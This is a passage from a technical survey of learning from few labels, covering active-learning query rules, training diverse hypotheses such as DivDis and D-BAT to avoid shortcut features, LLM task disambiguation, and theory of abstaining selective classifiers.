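| TREC (6) | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| Yahoo (10) | 57.3 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| Yelp (5) | 45.7 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 48.5 |

BALD beat entropy on four of the six datasets, which mildly supports measuring disagreement rather than total uncertainty. It beat random choice on three, one of them by only 0.05 points, and did worse on the other three. Its losses were larger than its gains, so it averaged 72.1% over the six datasets, compared with 73.5% for random choice. The clustering rule averaged 75.0% and beat random choice on all six.

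PromptAL, the method Xiang and colleagues propose, had the highest accuracy on five of the datasets. Its query rule combines uncertainty with two measures of diversity, but PromptAL also changes how the model processes each text, so its higher accuracy can't be attributed to the query rule alone. PLATIPUS's comparison with MAML had the same weakness.

### When the learner is TabPFN

If bad uncertainty estimates cause the cold start, the problem should be smaller for a model with good ones. TabPFN's probabilities are often well calibrated on small tables, and it can use new labels without retraining. Treerath and Pittorino (2026), in *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models*, tested it on 20 datasets. They began with one random example of each class and, in the main comparison, added ten labels at a time until they had 100. They scored each method by its Cohen's kappa, averaged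 over the labeling rounds. Kappa measures accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

TabPFN with an active rule had the best score on 15 datasets. On three others (Glass, Bank-Marketing and Tic-Tac-Toe), TabPFN with labels picked at random matched or beat every active rule. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, had the best score on the remaining two.

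The figure of 15 overstates the advantage of active selection, because it compares the best of four active rules on each dataset with a single random baseline. If all five methods were equally good and differed only by luck, at least one active rule would still beat random choice on four datasets in five, or 16 of the 20. In fact, one did so on 17. Luck can't explain everything, since some of the gaps are large. On Balance-scale, for example, the margin rule scored 0.81 and random choice 0.72. But comparing one rule at a time is fairer, and the next table does this using the published averages.

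| Active rule for TabPFN | Better than random | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| High entropy, then one from each cluster | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, from a shortlist made by a simple linear model | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Farthest from the labelled examples | 5 | 0 | 15 |

These counts include some tiny differences. If the margin rule made no difference, it would still win at least 12 of 18 untied comparisons about 12% of the time. Combining entropy with clusters has the best record, while spreading the labels out without regard to the predictions usually made results worse. Uncertainty did better on these tables than in the image experiments, which fits the idea that good probabilities help, but tables also differ from photographs in many other ways.

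Margin and entropy again come from one averaged prediction. Hofman and colleagues' method is closer to disagreement because it shifts a trained model's scores to find a range of plausible predictions. For each unlabelled example, they take the most probable class under one plausible prediction and measure how far its probability could fall below that of the top class under another. They used this score to choose examples for TabPFN on several datasets, counting a prediction as plausible if its likelihood was at least 80% of the best fit's. They present the results as evidence that the score finds informative examples. Because they compared it with random choice, the results can show that the score is useful, but not that it is more useful than TabPFN's ordinary margin.

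A similar approach could select examples for a language model's prompt. The model would classify each unlabelled text several times, and a person would label the texts on which its answers varied most. However, repeated answers reflect only the averaged prediction, so their variation would behave more like predictive entropy than like BALD, and would probably also favour ambiguous cases.

### What predicts success

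Researchers can't yet say in advance how many labels are enough. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes SelectAL, a procedure that tests one rule designed for small budgets and one designed for large budgets against random choice on the task at hand, then uses the result to decide which kind of rule to apply. Its decisions stayed the same when the researchers substituted other rules in the test. With only ten labels, though, such a comparison would probably be too noisy to rely on.

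Having more labels doesn't guarantee that disagreement will beat random choice either. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, IMDB had the most labels per class (16 at the start and 176 at the end), yet BALD had its worst result there, almost six points below random choice. On TREC, which had fewer labels per class (about five at the start and 59 at the end), BALD was two points above random choice.

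Outliers can make these rules no better than random choice, whatever the label budget. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active-learning methods, including BALD, on questions about pictures. They used four datasets and five models, and started with hundreds to hundreds of thousands of labels. None of the methods consistently beat random choice. To find out why, they trained a model on the full set of labelled questions and tracked its confidence in each correct answer. In one large dataset, the model never learned to answer 25% to 30% of the questions. Some required reading words in the picture, such as "What is the word on the wall?", and others required outside knowledge. The active-learning methods selected these questions first.

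BALD can avoid unanswerable questions only if one of the hypotheses is right. If no setting of the network's weights can read a word on a wall, the samples may keep disagreeing about questions that depend on it, however many labels they receive. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the hardest half of the pool, the active methods became up to two or three times as label-efficient as random choice. Removing only a quarter or a tenth helped less. They identified the hard questions by training on all the labels, which aren't available to a learner that is still choosing what to label.

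Treerath and Pittorino warn that uncertainty rules can also favor noisy or atypical examples. On Adult, one of their noisier datasets, the margin rule scored 0.32, compared with 0.30 for random choice. The rule that used a linear model's shortlist scored 0.36 and varied less between runs. They suggest that the shortlist makes selection less sensitive to atypical points.

With very few labels, having an example of every class may matter most. Five random photographs from five equally common classes include only 3.4 of the classes on average, and they include all five less than 4% of the time. In Bae and colleagues' results for Baseline++ on birds, random choice reached 51.0% with five labels, but 68.4% when the researchers made sure that each class had one. With 25 labels, which almost always include every class, the difference shrank from 17 points to three. Balance doesn't explain all of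 TypiClust's success, because Hacohen and colleagues found that TypiClust also beat random sets with equal numbers from each class.

Disagreement can't reliably find a class that is missing from the labelled data. If the learner has no labelled herons, every sampled hypothesis may label herons as storks, and because the hypotheses agree, the learner will request labels for other examples instead. Treerath and Pittorino avoid this by starting with one labelled example of each class. In practice somebody has to find those examples first, and if one class is a rare disease, that search could take more labels than the learner would have requested.

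## Training hypotheses to differ and choosing among them with a few labels

Disagreement can guide labelling only if the hypotheses differ, and networks that differ only in their random seed are often too alike. One reason is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore the others. Teney and colleagues showed how strong this bias can be by training networks on collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle, where any one of the four pictures was enough to predict the label. A network trained in the usual way used only a few pixels of the digit. It was about 99% accurate on test collages where the digit determined the label, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, where one of the other pictures did.

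Ten such networks would probably all be digit classifiers, so they would agree on almost every new collage, even though the training labels don't show which picture matters. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a medical case of the same problem. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, the ones who still need a diagnosis.

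### DivDis: heads that predict independently

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains hypotheses to differ and then uses a few labels to choose one. Their running example is a classifier for cows and camels. Every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand, so a rule about the animal and a rule about the background both fit perfectly. The learner also has a pool of unlabelled photographs from the setting where it will be used, and some of these show cows on sand or camels on grass. The method has five steps:

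1. Build a network with a shared body, which turns a photograph into numerical features, and several small classifiers on top, called *heads*. Each head is one hypothesis.
2. Train every head to label the labelled photographs correctly.
3. At the same time, penalise each pair of heads if one head's predictions on the unlabelled pool reveal the other's.
4. Rank the pool by how far apart the heads' predictions are, and ask a person to label the photographs at the top.
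5. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

Steps 2 and 3 together minimise

$$\sum_i L(h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the error on the labelled photographs and $\hat y_i$ is head $i$'s label for a random photograph from the pool. The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' labels across the whole pool. (BALD also uses mutual information, but between the label of one input and the choice of hypothesis.) The last term keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix $p(y)$. Without it, a head could label the whole pool "cow" and be trivially independent of every other head.

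Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the pool, and the first head has learned the background rule. The table compares three possible second heads.

| Second head | Share of the pool on which the heads disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 0% | 1 bit |
| Reverse of the background rule | 100% | 1 bit |
| Animal rule | 50% | 0 bits |

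A head that reverses every answer of the first disagrees with it as much as possible, but it still uses only the background. Lee and colleagues therefore aim for heads that are independent rather than opposed. The animal rule has zero mutual information with the background rule because sand in a photograph doesn't help predict which animal is in it.

Choosing between the heads takes few labels. In a test on images that joined a digit to a picture of a car or truck, one label on a disputed image was enough to find the better of two heads. Labelling random images also worked, with a budget of 32. For random labels, Lee and colleagues prove that

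$$\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to find the best of $N$ heads with probability $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next. With two heads, a difference of 50 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to 36 labels, and with 20 heads it rises only to 54. The bound is cautious. If the two heads follow the animal and background rules exactly, five random labels have a 97% chance of including a disputed photograph, and one of those settles the choice.

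### Tests with a perfect shortcut

The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Lee and colleagues removed the minority of training images that showed a waterbird over land or a landbird over water, which left 4,555 images. The unlabelled pool contained all four combinations of bird type and background. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations.

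| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinarily trained network | 7.0% |
| Ensemble of two networks | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of two, with labels used to pick one | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

Using labels to pick a member of the ordinary ensemble added only 1.2 points. Both networks had presumably learned the background, so there was no good hypothesis to pick. Nearly all of DivDis's advantage therefore came from training the heads to differ.

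With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also outperformed two methods that had 128. One added the new labelled examples to the training set, and the other trained a network on the original data and then refitted its last layer on the new examples. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis because it also learned from the unlabelled pool. DivDis used the four labels only to choose between heads that had already learned from thousands of labelled images, so this is not few-shot learning in the sense of the face task.

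Results on CelebA, the dataset behind the face task, were more mixed. Lee and colleagues made four tasks in which a second attribute perfectly predicted the label during training. When the label was an open mouth and the shortcut was lipstick, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.0% with ordinary training to 85.6% with DivDis. When the label was heavy makeup and the shortcut was big lips, it rose from 23.0% to 73.5%. But when the label was wavy hair and the shortcut was high cheekbones, it fell from 71.9% to 67.1%. Ordinary training had done comparatively well on that task, so the network may already have relied on the right feature, in which case training the heads to differ could only lower accuracy.

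The gain was also small on the chest X-rays, where the shortcut arose naturally. For patients with no drain, the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one rose from 0.717 to 0.737. Success on Waterbirds also may not carry over to other data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared a range of methods on several datasets with shortcuts. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do worse on another benchmark, NICO++.

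### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second must also fit the labelled data, but for each unlabelled input it pays a penalty of

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

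where $p_m(y)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to label $y$. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would give different labels if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model gives a cow on sand a 95% chance of being a camel. The penalty is 2.35 if the second model does the same, and 0.10 if it gives "cow" 95%.

On images that joined a digit to a picture of a coat or a dress, D-BAT raised accuracy at recognising the clothing from 52.9% with ordinary training to 94.8%. When cars and trucks replaced the clothing, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% if the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles. On Camelyon17, where a classifier must detect tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% using unlabelled images from that hospital, and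 to 88.8% using unlabelled images from a different one.

However, the second model can satisfy the penalty without learning any new feature. If the unlabelled images look different from the labelled ones, perhaps because another laboratory stained the tissue, the model can learn to detect the difference and reverse its answers on the unlabelled images. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also warn that a strong penalty may force the second model to be wrong if the first is already right. Their penalty weights ranged from one-millionth to 1, depending on the experiment.

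### How the unlabelled pool decides which method works

The two groups disagree about which penalty is right. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if the unlabelled pool contains only inputs that break the pattern, the true rule and the shortcut always give opposite labels, so their mutual information is as high as possible and DivDis would reject the pair it is meant to find. Lee and colleagues object to training for opposite predictions because a reversed rule uses the same features as the original. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed that each objection is correct for a different kind of pool.

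If the pool contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal rule contradicts the background rule on every photograph, and D-BAT rewards this disagreement. DivDis favors a rule that agrees with the background rule on half the photographs, so it would learn a mixture of the two features. If all four combinations are equally common, the animal rule agrees with the background rule on half the photographs, so DivDis would favor it. D-BAT would instead push its second model to label cows on grass as camels, contradicting the training labels. Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple problem of classifying points on a plane, using a version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses one at a time.

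They then varied the pool for images that joined digits to vehicles, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the pool moved away from each method's ideal. The effect was much smaller on real faces, where the label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender. When the share of unlabelled faces that broke the pattern dropped from all to half, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while the accuracy of one-at-a-time DivDis rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. When no faces broke it, both were only about 74% accurate. So including some exceptions in the pool may matter more than getting their share right.

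Neither penalty quite fits the face task. If all eight combinations of attributes are equally common, any two of the three valid rules agree on three-quarters of faces, so D-BAT would push its models well away from those rules. DivDis fits better, but the mutual information between two valid rules is 0.07 bits rather than zero, so its penalty would also pull the heads slightly away from them.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) trains the heads to disagree on only part of the pool. The user sets a minimum share of inputs on which the heads should disagree. Training finds the inputs where they are already most likely to disagree, makes them disagree more confidently there, and leaves the rest alone. Averaged over six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true share was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best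 when the true share was at least that high, but poorly when it was lower. ACE assumes less than the other methods, since the minimum only has to be no higher than the true share, but the user still has to choose or estimate it.

Other researchers try to avoid collecting a pool. Scimeca et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, use an image generator to create new combinations of features for the models to disagree on. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does without the separate unlabelled dataset. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images and makes the heads disagree on those. This may help to flag unfamiliar images, as intended, but it seems less suited to finding alternative rules, because a blurred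 image of a cow on grass still contains both the cow and the grass.

### Why differing is not enough

Hypotheses can differ greatly and all be useless. For example, four unlabelled photographs with two possible labels each can be labelled with exactly two errors in six ways and with four errors in one way. Any two of these seven labellings agree on at most two photographs, and none is right on more than two. Benoit and colleagues use the same construction to prove that $n$ unlabelled inputs allow $2n-1$ such hypotheses. With 1,024 photographs, a learner could have 2,047 very different hypotheses and still do no better than guessing. Fitting the training set does not rule these hypotheses out, because a flexible network can fit the labelled data while giving the new inputs any labels.

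Networks tend to learn patterns that are easy for them rather than labellings picked at random, and DivDis and D-BAT work when the right rule is among those patterns. Much of this tendency comes from *pretraining*, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.3% with a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, but 28.9% with the same kind of network trained from scratch. Benoit and colleagues always assumed that the best available hypothesis would be chosen, so more labels for choosing among hypotheses could not have raised the lower figure.

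The kind of pretrained network matters too. With every training bird on its usual background, DivDis scored 70.5% with the best of ten networks and 49.4% with the second best. A vision transformer that came first on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, scored only 22.7% on the birds. Changing the unlabelled pool could even reverse which of two networks worked better with D-BAT. With one pool, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a ResNet, a common image network, 56.7%. With another, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. These pools were constructed to produce the reversal, so the result doesn't show how often it happens.

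On Waterbirds, training more hypotheses did not make up for a poor choice of network. Going from two to five produced no meaningful improvement, and 64 DivDis heads did worse than a few. But Waterbirds has one obvious shortcut, so two heads may be enough. On the four-picture collages, Lee and colleagues found that going from two heads to four raised the best head's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.1% on house numbers and from 62.5% to 66.1% on clothing. The face task would need at least three heads, one for each valid rule.

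Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different type of network or pretraining. That could help, but mixing model types doesn't always make predictions more varied. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) replaced one classifier in a committee with a support vector machine. On network-security data, disagreement rose from 14% to 23% of cases and the members' errors became less correlated. On hospital data about diabetes patients, the same replacement cut disagreement from 45% to 21%, and the errors became much more correlated.

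### What a person can add

Once the hypotheses differ, a person can choose between them by labelling a disputed input. This requires no understanding of how the classifiers work. It does depend on the label being right, because with two heads a single wrong label selects the wrong one. If each label has an independent 5% chance of error, one label picks the wrong head 5% of the time, while the majority of three labels does so only 0.7% of the time. (This assumes that each head follows its rule exactly.)

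A person can also choose between hypotheses by checking which parts of an image each one relies on. Grad-CAM highlights the parts that most affect a prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to the two heads trained on images of digits joined to vehicles. Both heads gave a training image the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the label should depend on the vehicle can choose the second head without labelling anything from the new setting. The evidence is a handful of example images, which don't show how reliably people can choose this way. Grad-CAM also shows only which regions affect a prediction, not which features within them. In the face task, it would probably separate a rule about hats from one about mouths, but two rules that both depend on signs of age around the mouth could produce the same highlighting.

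Sometimes the candidates differ less clearly, and choosing among them takes more labels. Teney and colleagues trained a varied set of classifiers on Camelyon17 and found that accuracy on the original hospitals did not predict accuracy on new ones. The best classifier for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. Labelling 1% of the test hospital's images was enough to rank the classifiers almost perfectly, but this still required nearly 1,000 labels.

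If the hypotheses are rules written in words, a person can read them and choose among them directly. For the faces, we would ask the person which two of the three attributes matter. The answer would settle the task at once, whereas the label of the young man in the hat could leave two possible rules. But the person has to know the rule and be able to state it, and many people can recognise a tumour or a good photograph without being able to say exactly how.

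### Asking questions about an ambiguous task

The same idea applies when someone gives a language model an ambiguous request. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, treat each possible solution as a hypothesis and each answer from the user as a label. Their procedure repeats these steps:

1. Sample several solutions that satisfy everything the user has specified so far.
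2. Generate several questions that might distinguish them.
3. Work out how each sampled solution would answer each question, and ask the user the question that divides the solutions most evenly.
4. Add the answer to the request and start again.

If $H$ is the set of remaining solutions and $H_a$ the subset consistent with answer $a$, the expected uncertainty after a question is

$$\sum_a \frac{|H_a|}{|H|} \log_2 |H_a|.$$

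Eight equally likely programs start with 3 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question that splits them evenly leaves 2 bits, while one that splits them seven to one leaves 2.46 bits on average. Asking the user to pick from all eight would leave no uncertainty, but the user would have to read all eight programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore prefer questions with few possible answers, and their formula can subtract a penalty for questions that are hard to answer.

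Kobalczyk and colleagues deliberately give every solution equal weight, because a language model's preferences reflect what people usually want, and a particular user may want something else. They contrast their approach with one they associate with Tamkin and colleagues, in which the model fills in missing details from the instructions and its earlier experience. That saves the user effort when the request is typical, but asking the user is safer when their intention is unusual or a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

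They tested the method on a game of twenty questions and on writing code, and it did better than having the model think up a question directly. They suggest that models are better at producing solutions than at judging which question would distinguish between those solutions. The *QuestBench* (2025) benchmark tests whether language models can ask the right question in reasoning tasks.

The method assumes that users answer truthfully. A wrong answer could rule out the solution the user wants, and "I don't know" uses up a question without ruling out any solutions. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat both as random noise and leave them out of the calculation. The sampled solutions may also differ because the model made mistakes, even if the request is clear. A question that separates a correct program from a faulty one can still be useful, but the user is then doing some of the model's debugging.

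### When no candidate is right

If none of the candidates has learned the right rule, the best available choice is only the least bad one, though it may look like a success. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right about any disputed input, so after a single label one head always has a perfect score, even if both rules are wrong. If the true labels are unrelated to the heads' disagreements, there is still a 12.5% chance that one of the heads is right on all of four disputed inputs, and a 3% chance that one is right on all of six. Labeling a few more inputs than the minimum therefore helps check whether either rule is right. If the better head is right on only nine of 16 disputed inputs, probably neither has learned the right rule.

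Even a head that matched all 16 labels could still be wrong on inputs where the two heads agree, because only disputed inputs were labeled. Finding errors that both heads make also requires labeling some randomly chosen inputs.

If the check fails, the learner can add the new labels to the training data and train new heads, which must then fit the cases the old ones got wrong. But 16 new labels among 4,555 would have little influence unless training gave them extra weight. Kobalczyk and colleagues' procedure is more flexible because it samples new solutions after every answer, so a solution missing from the first batch can appear later if the model is capable of producing it. A person choosing between written rules can also reject all of them. If the true rule in the face task were about earrings, someone who knew that could say so when shown the written rules, but someone labelling photographs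 could only keep marking the heads' answers wrong.

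## Withholding predictions on which the hypotheses disagree

A classifier that can't request more labels can still use disagreement by answering only where its hypotheses agree and passing every other input to a person. In the face task, such a classifier answers for five of the eight combinations of attributes and is never wrong if one of the three rules is true. Its best guess for each of the other three combinations would be "negative", which is wrong for one of them. The classifier therefore withholds answers on three-eighths of faces to avoid errors on one-eighth.

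### From agreement to trust

The case for trusting a unanimous label is a short argument:

1. The right rule is in the hypothesis class.
2. The labels on the training examples are correct.
3. The learner has considered every rule in the class that fits those examples.
4. All of these rules give the new input the same label.

Therefore, that label is right.

The argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the right rule fits the examples. Premise 3 places it among the rules considered, and premise 4 then implies that it gives the new input the shared label. No step involves a probability, so the conclusion holds however unlikely the right rule seemed beforehand. It also holds for unusual inputs, as long as the same rule still determines their labels. However, premise 4 is the only one the learner can check by looking at the predictions.

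Sampling replaces premise 3 with a weaker one, that the learner has considered some of the rules that fit. The argument is then no longer valid, because the learner may never have drawn the right rule. The conclusion can still be probable if the right rule is like one more random draw from the same source. In that case, unanimous samples make it unlikely that a large group of rules disagrees with them, though the samples can easily miss a small group. Sampling therefore requires a roughly correct prior, which the full argument doesn't require.

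### Answering only where every fitting rule agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe an abstaining classifier as a pair of functions. The first, $f$, assigns a label to every input, and the second, $g$, is 1 where the classifier answers and 0 where it abstains. The answered share and the error rate among answered inputs are

$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{P\big[f(X) \neq Y \text{ and } g(X) = 1\big]}{\Phi}.$$

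In *perfect selective classification*, $R$ must be zero with certainty. A classifier that never answers meets this requirement, so the difficulty is to answer as often as possible. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy picks any rule from the version space and answers only outside the disagreement region. All rules in the version space agree on the label of each answered input, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the answers.

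They also prove that no other error-free strategy answers more inputs. Suppose another strategy answers "positive" for an input on which two fitting rules disagree. One of those rules labels the input negative, and the training data doesn't rule it out as the true rule. If it is the true rule, the answer is wrong. An error-free strategy must be right whichever fitting rule is true, so it has to abstain on such inputs.

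The learner can sometimes satisfy premise 3 without listing or sampling the rules. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new input to the training set as a positive example and test whether any flat boundary still separates the classes, then repeat the test with the input as a negative example. If both tests succeed, two classifiers that fit the training data disagree on the input, so the learner abstains. If only one succeeds, all of the infinitely many classifiers that fit the training data give the input the label used in that test.

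### The refused inputs are the ones to label

The label of any refused input would eliminate at least one rule. Cohn and colleagues' active learner requests labels for exactly these inputs, so the chance that it requests the next label equals the share of inputs that the abstaining classifier refuses. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012) use this link in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* to turn proofs that refusals fall quickly into proofs that an active learner needs few labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) relies on the same link, with and without errors in the labels.

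When the classifier declines to make a prediction for a patient, a clinic could have a doctor make the diagnosis and add it to the training labels, which would reduce later refusals. With a limited labelling budget, it makes sense to start with inputs that split the rules evenly. A perfect selective classifier, however, must refuse an input even if only one rule in a thousand disagrees with the rest.

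### How quickly the answered share grows

For the cut-off on a blood measurement, refusals quickly become rare. The classifier refuses to answer only for patients whose measurements fall in the gap between the known negatives and the known positives. After 98 random labels, this gap contains an average of 2% of patients. If the classifier learns each patient's true label after deciding whether to answer, it refuses about 13 of the first 1,000 patients on average and is never wrong about the rest.

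*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* explains the fall with an argument that applies to any class. Put the new input together with the $m$ labelled ones. If all of them are random draws from the same source, any of the $m+1$ is equally likely to be the new one. The classifier refuses an input only if the other $m$ examples don't settle its label, which means that removing this example would enlarge the version space. Let $\hat n$ be the size of the smallest subset of the examples that leaves the same version space as all of them. Every such input belongs to that subset, so the average refused share is at most

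$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat n]}{m+1}.$$

For a cut-off, $\hat n$ is at most two, because the highest negative and the lowest positive determine the gap.

The largest value that $\hat n$ can take for a class is its *star number*, which Hanneke and Yang (2014) define in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. It is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for some choice of central rule, each input has a rival rule that disagrees with the central rule on that input and on no other in the set. If the star number is large, a learner may have to check many inputs one at a time, because each label might rule out only one rival.

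The table gives star numbers for several classes and the limit on average refusals after 99 random labels.

| Hypothesis class | Star number | Average refused share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A cut-off on one measurement | 2 | 2% |
| A range covering at least a fifth of the scale | 10 to 12 | 12% |
| Exactly one of 1,000 gene variants causes the disease | 999 | no guarantee |
| A range of any width | infinite | no guarantee |
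| Linear classifiers with two or more features | infinite | no guarantee |

Suppose each patient carries one of the 1,000 variants, all equally common, and exactly one variant causes the disease. Each healthy patient rules out only the variant they carry. After 100 healthy patients, about 905 variants remain possible causes, so the classifier must withhold predictions for roughly 90% of new patients, even though predicting that everyone is healthy would be wrong for only one patient in 1,000.

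El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for a class of $|H|$ rules, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the answered share is at least

$$1 - \frac{|H| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 1,000 rules and 95% confidence, guaranteeing that the classifier answers at least 90% of cases takes about 7,000 labels. The usual guarantee for a classifier that always answers depends on $\ln |H|$ rather than $|H|$, and needs only about 100 labels to bring the error below 10%. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class much like the gene variants to show that the dependence on $|H|$ can't be avoided in general.

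Even when the star number is infinite, the classifier can sometimes answer. Suppose the disease occurs only when a measurement lies in some range, which may be very narrow, and that 5% of patients have it. A random sample of 20 labeled patients has a 36% chance of including no positives. In that case, a narrow range around any new patient's measurement would still fit the data, so the classifier can't answer for anyone new. Once the sample includes a positive patient, everyone beyond the nearest negative on either side must be negative, and the classifier can answer for most patients.

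Sometimes, though, the answered share stays at zero however many labels the learner has. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with two features, in which the positive and negative inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. Between any two neighbouring labelled points, the arc curves out towards the other class, so a straight line can cut off a new point there without misclassifying any labelled one. The hypotheses therefore disagree on every new input, even though an ordinary linear classifier would become more accurate as labels were added.

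Some distributions avoid this problem. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that if the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, the share of inputs that a linear classifier answers approaches 100% as the number of labels $m$ grows. But their bound on $\hat n$ grows as $(\log m)^d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so it doesn't help with small datasets. With ten features and 100 labels, that factor is over four million.

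### If every function is allowed, nothing is unanimous

Suppose the hypothesis class contains every possible labelling of the inputs. Then for any hypothesis that fits the training data and any new input, the class also contains a hypothesis that differs only on that input. Both fit the training data equally well, so the hypotheses that fit the data never all agree on a new input.

The face task is a small example of this. When a rule may combine the three attributes in any way, 64 rules fit the ten images, and they split 32 to 32 on each of the six combinations missing from those images. The classifier can therefore answer only for the two combinations it has seen, which are a quarter of all faces. Allowing only rules that require exactly two attributes raises the answered share to five-eighths. The images are the same, so the whole increase comes from this restriction, and the new answers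 are only as trustworthy as the reasons for it.

Ordinary classes can be just as permissive when examples are few. A common few-shot method fits a linear classifier to several hundred features from a pretrained network. With 512 features, linear classifiers can give any combination of labels to as many as 513 photographs, barring exact coincidences among their features. Ten labelled photographs and a new one are far fewer than that, so for any new photograph, some of the classifiers that fit the ten label it positive and others label it negative. If several trained classifiers nevertheless agree, it is because the training procedure tends to select certain fitting classifiers, such as those with small weights. Their agreement is evidence about the label only if that tendency suits the task.

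### Accepting a few errors in exchange for more answers

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, argue that abstaining on every disputed input can be too cautious. They consider a disease that occurs in several separate ranges of a measurement, one of which is very rare. A learner that abstains on every disputed input may have to refuse nearly everyone, because any new patient could be in the rare range. Their alternative is to answer only if the nearest labelled patients on either side of the new one have the same label. Each mistake reveals a boundary unknown to the learner, so the number of ranges limits the total number of mistakes, however many patients arrive.

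They extend the idea to any class with a finite VC dimension $d$, if the learner knows how ordinary inputs are distributed and sees the true labels of the inputs it answers. Over $T$ inputs, the learner is expected to make at most $d^2 \ln T$ errors and refuse at most $6d$ ordinary inputs. For $d = 3$ and 1,000 inputs, the limits are 62 errors and 18 refusals. These limits hold even if an adversary inserts any number of strange inputs, as long as their labels follow the true rule, but refusals of inserted inputs don't count towards the limit.

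Sampling also relaxes the strict rule, but in a less controlled way. In the gene example, 904 of the 905 surviving rules label a patient with a suspect variant healthy. Ten rules drawn at random would all do so 99% of the time, and a classifier that relied on them would answer for nearly everyone with very few errors. Missing the rare rule that disagrees is useful here, but only because the remaining variants are equally likely to be the cause. If the sampler tended to leave out the rule for the true variant, the sampled rules would still agree, and the classifier would label patients who are ill as healthy.

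*Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) starts with one reasonably accurate classifier and uses its mistakes to learn where to abstain, instead of requiring unanimity. This helps when requiring unanimity would mean abstaining on every input, but the learner needs enough labelled mistakes to find a pattern in them, and a few-shot problem may supply only one or two.

### With noisy labels, the promise is weaker

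If some labels are wrong, or no rule in the class is right, a unanimous version space guarantees nothing. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, replaced the promise of correctness with a promise to match the best rule in the class. Whenever the classifier answers, it gives the label that this best rule would give. They develop the method further in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015), where they call it the low-error selective strategy, or LESS:

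1. Find the rule with the fewest errors on the training data.
2. Keep every rule whose training error rate is within a set margin of that minimum.
3. Answer only where all the rules that remain agree, and abstain elsewhere.

The margin is wide enough that, with high probability, the best rule survives step 2. It equals $2\sigma(m, \delta/4, d)$, where

$$\sigma(m, \delta, d) = 2\sqrt{\frac{2d \ln(2em/d) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

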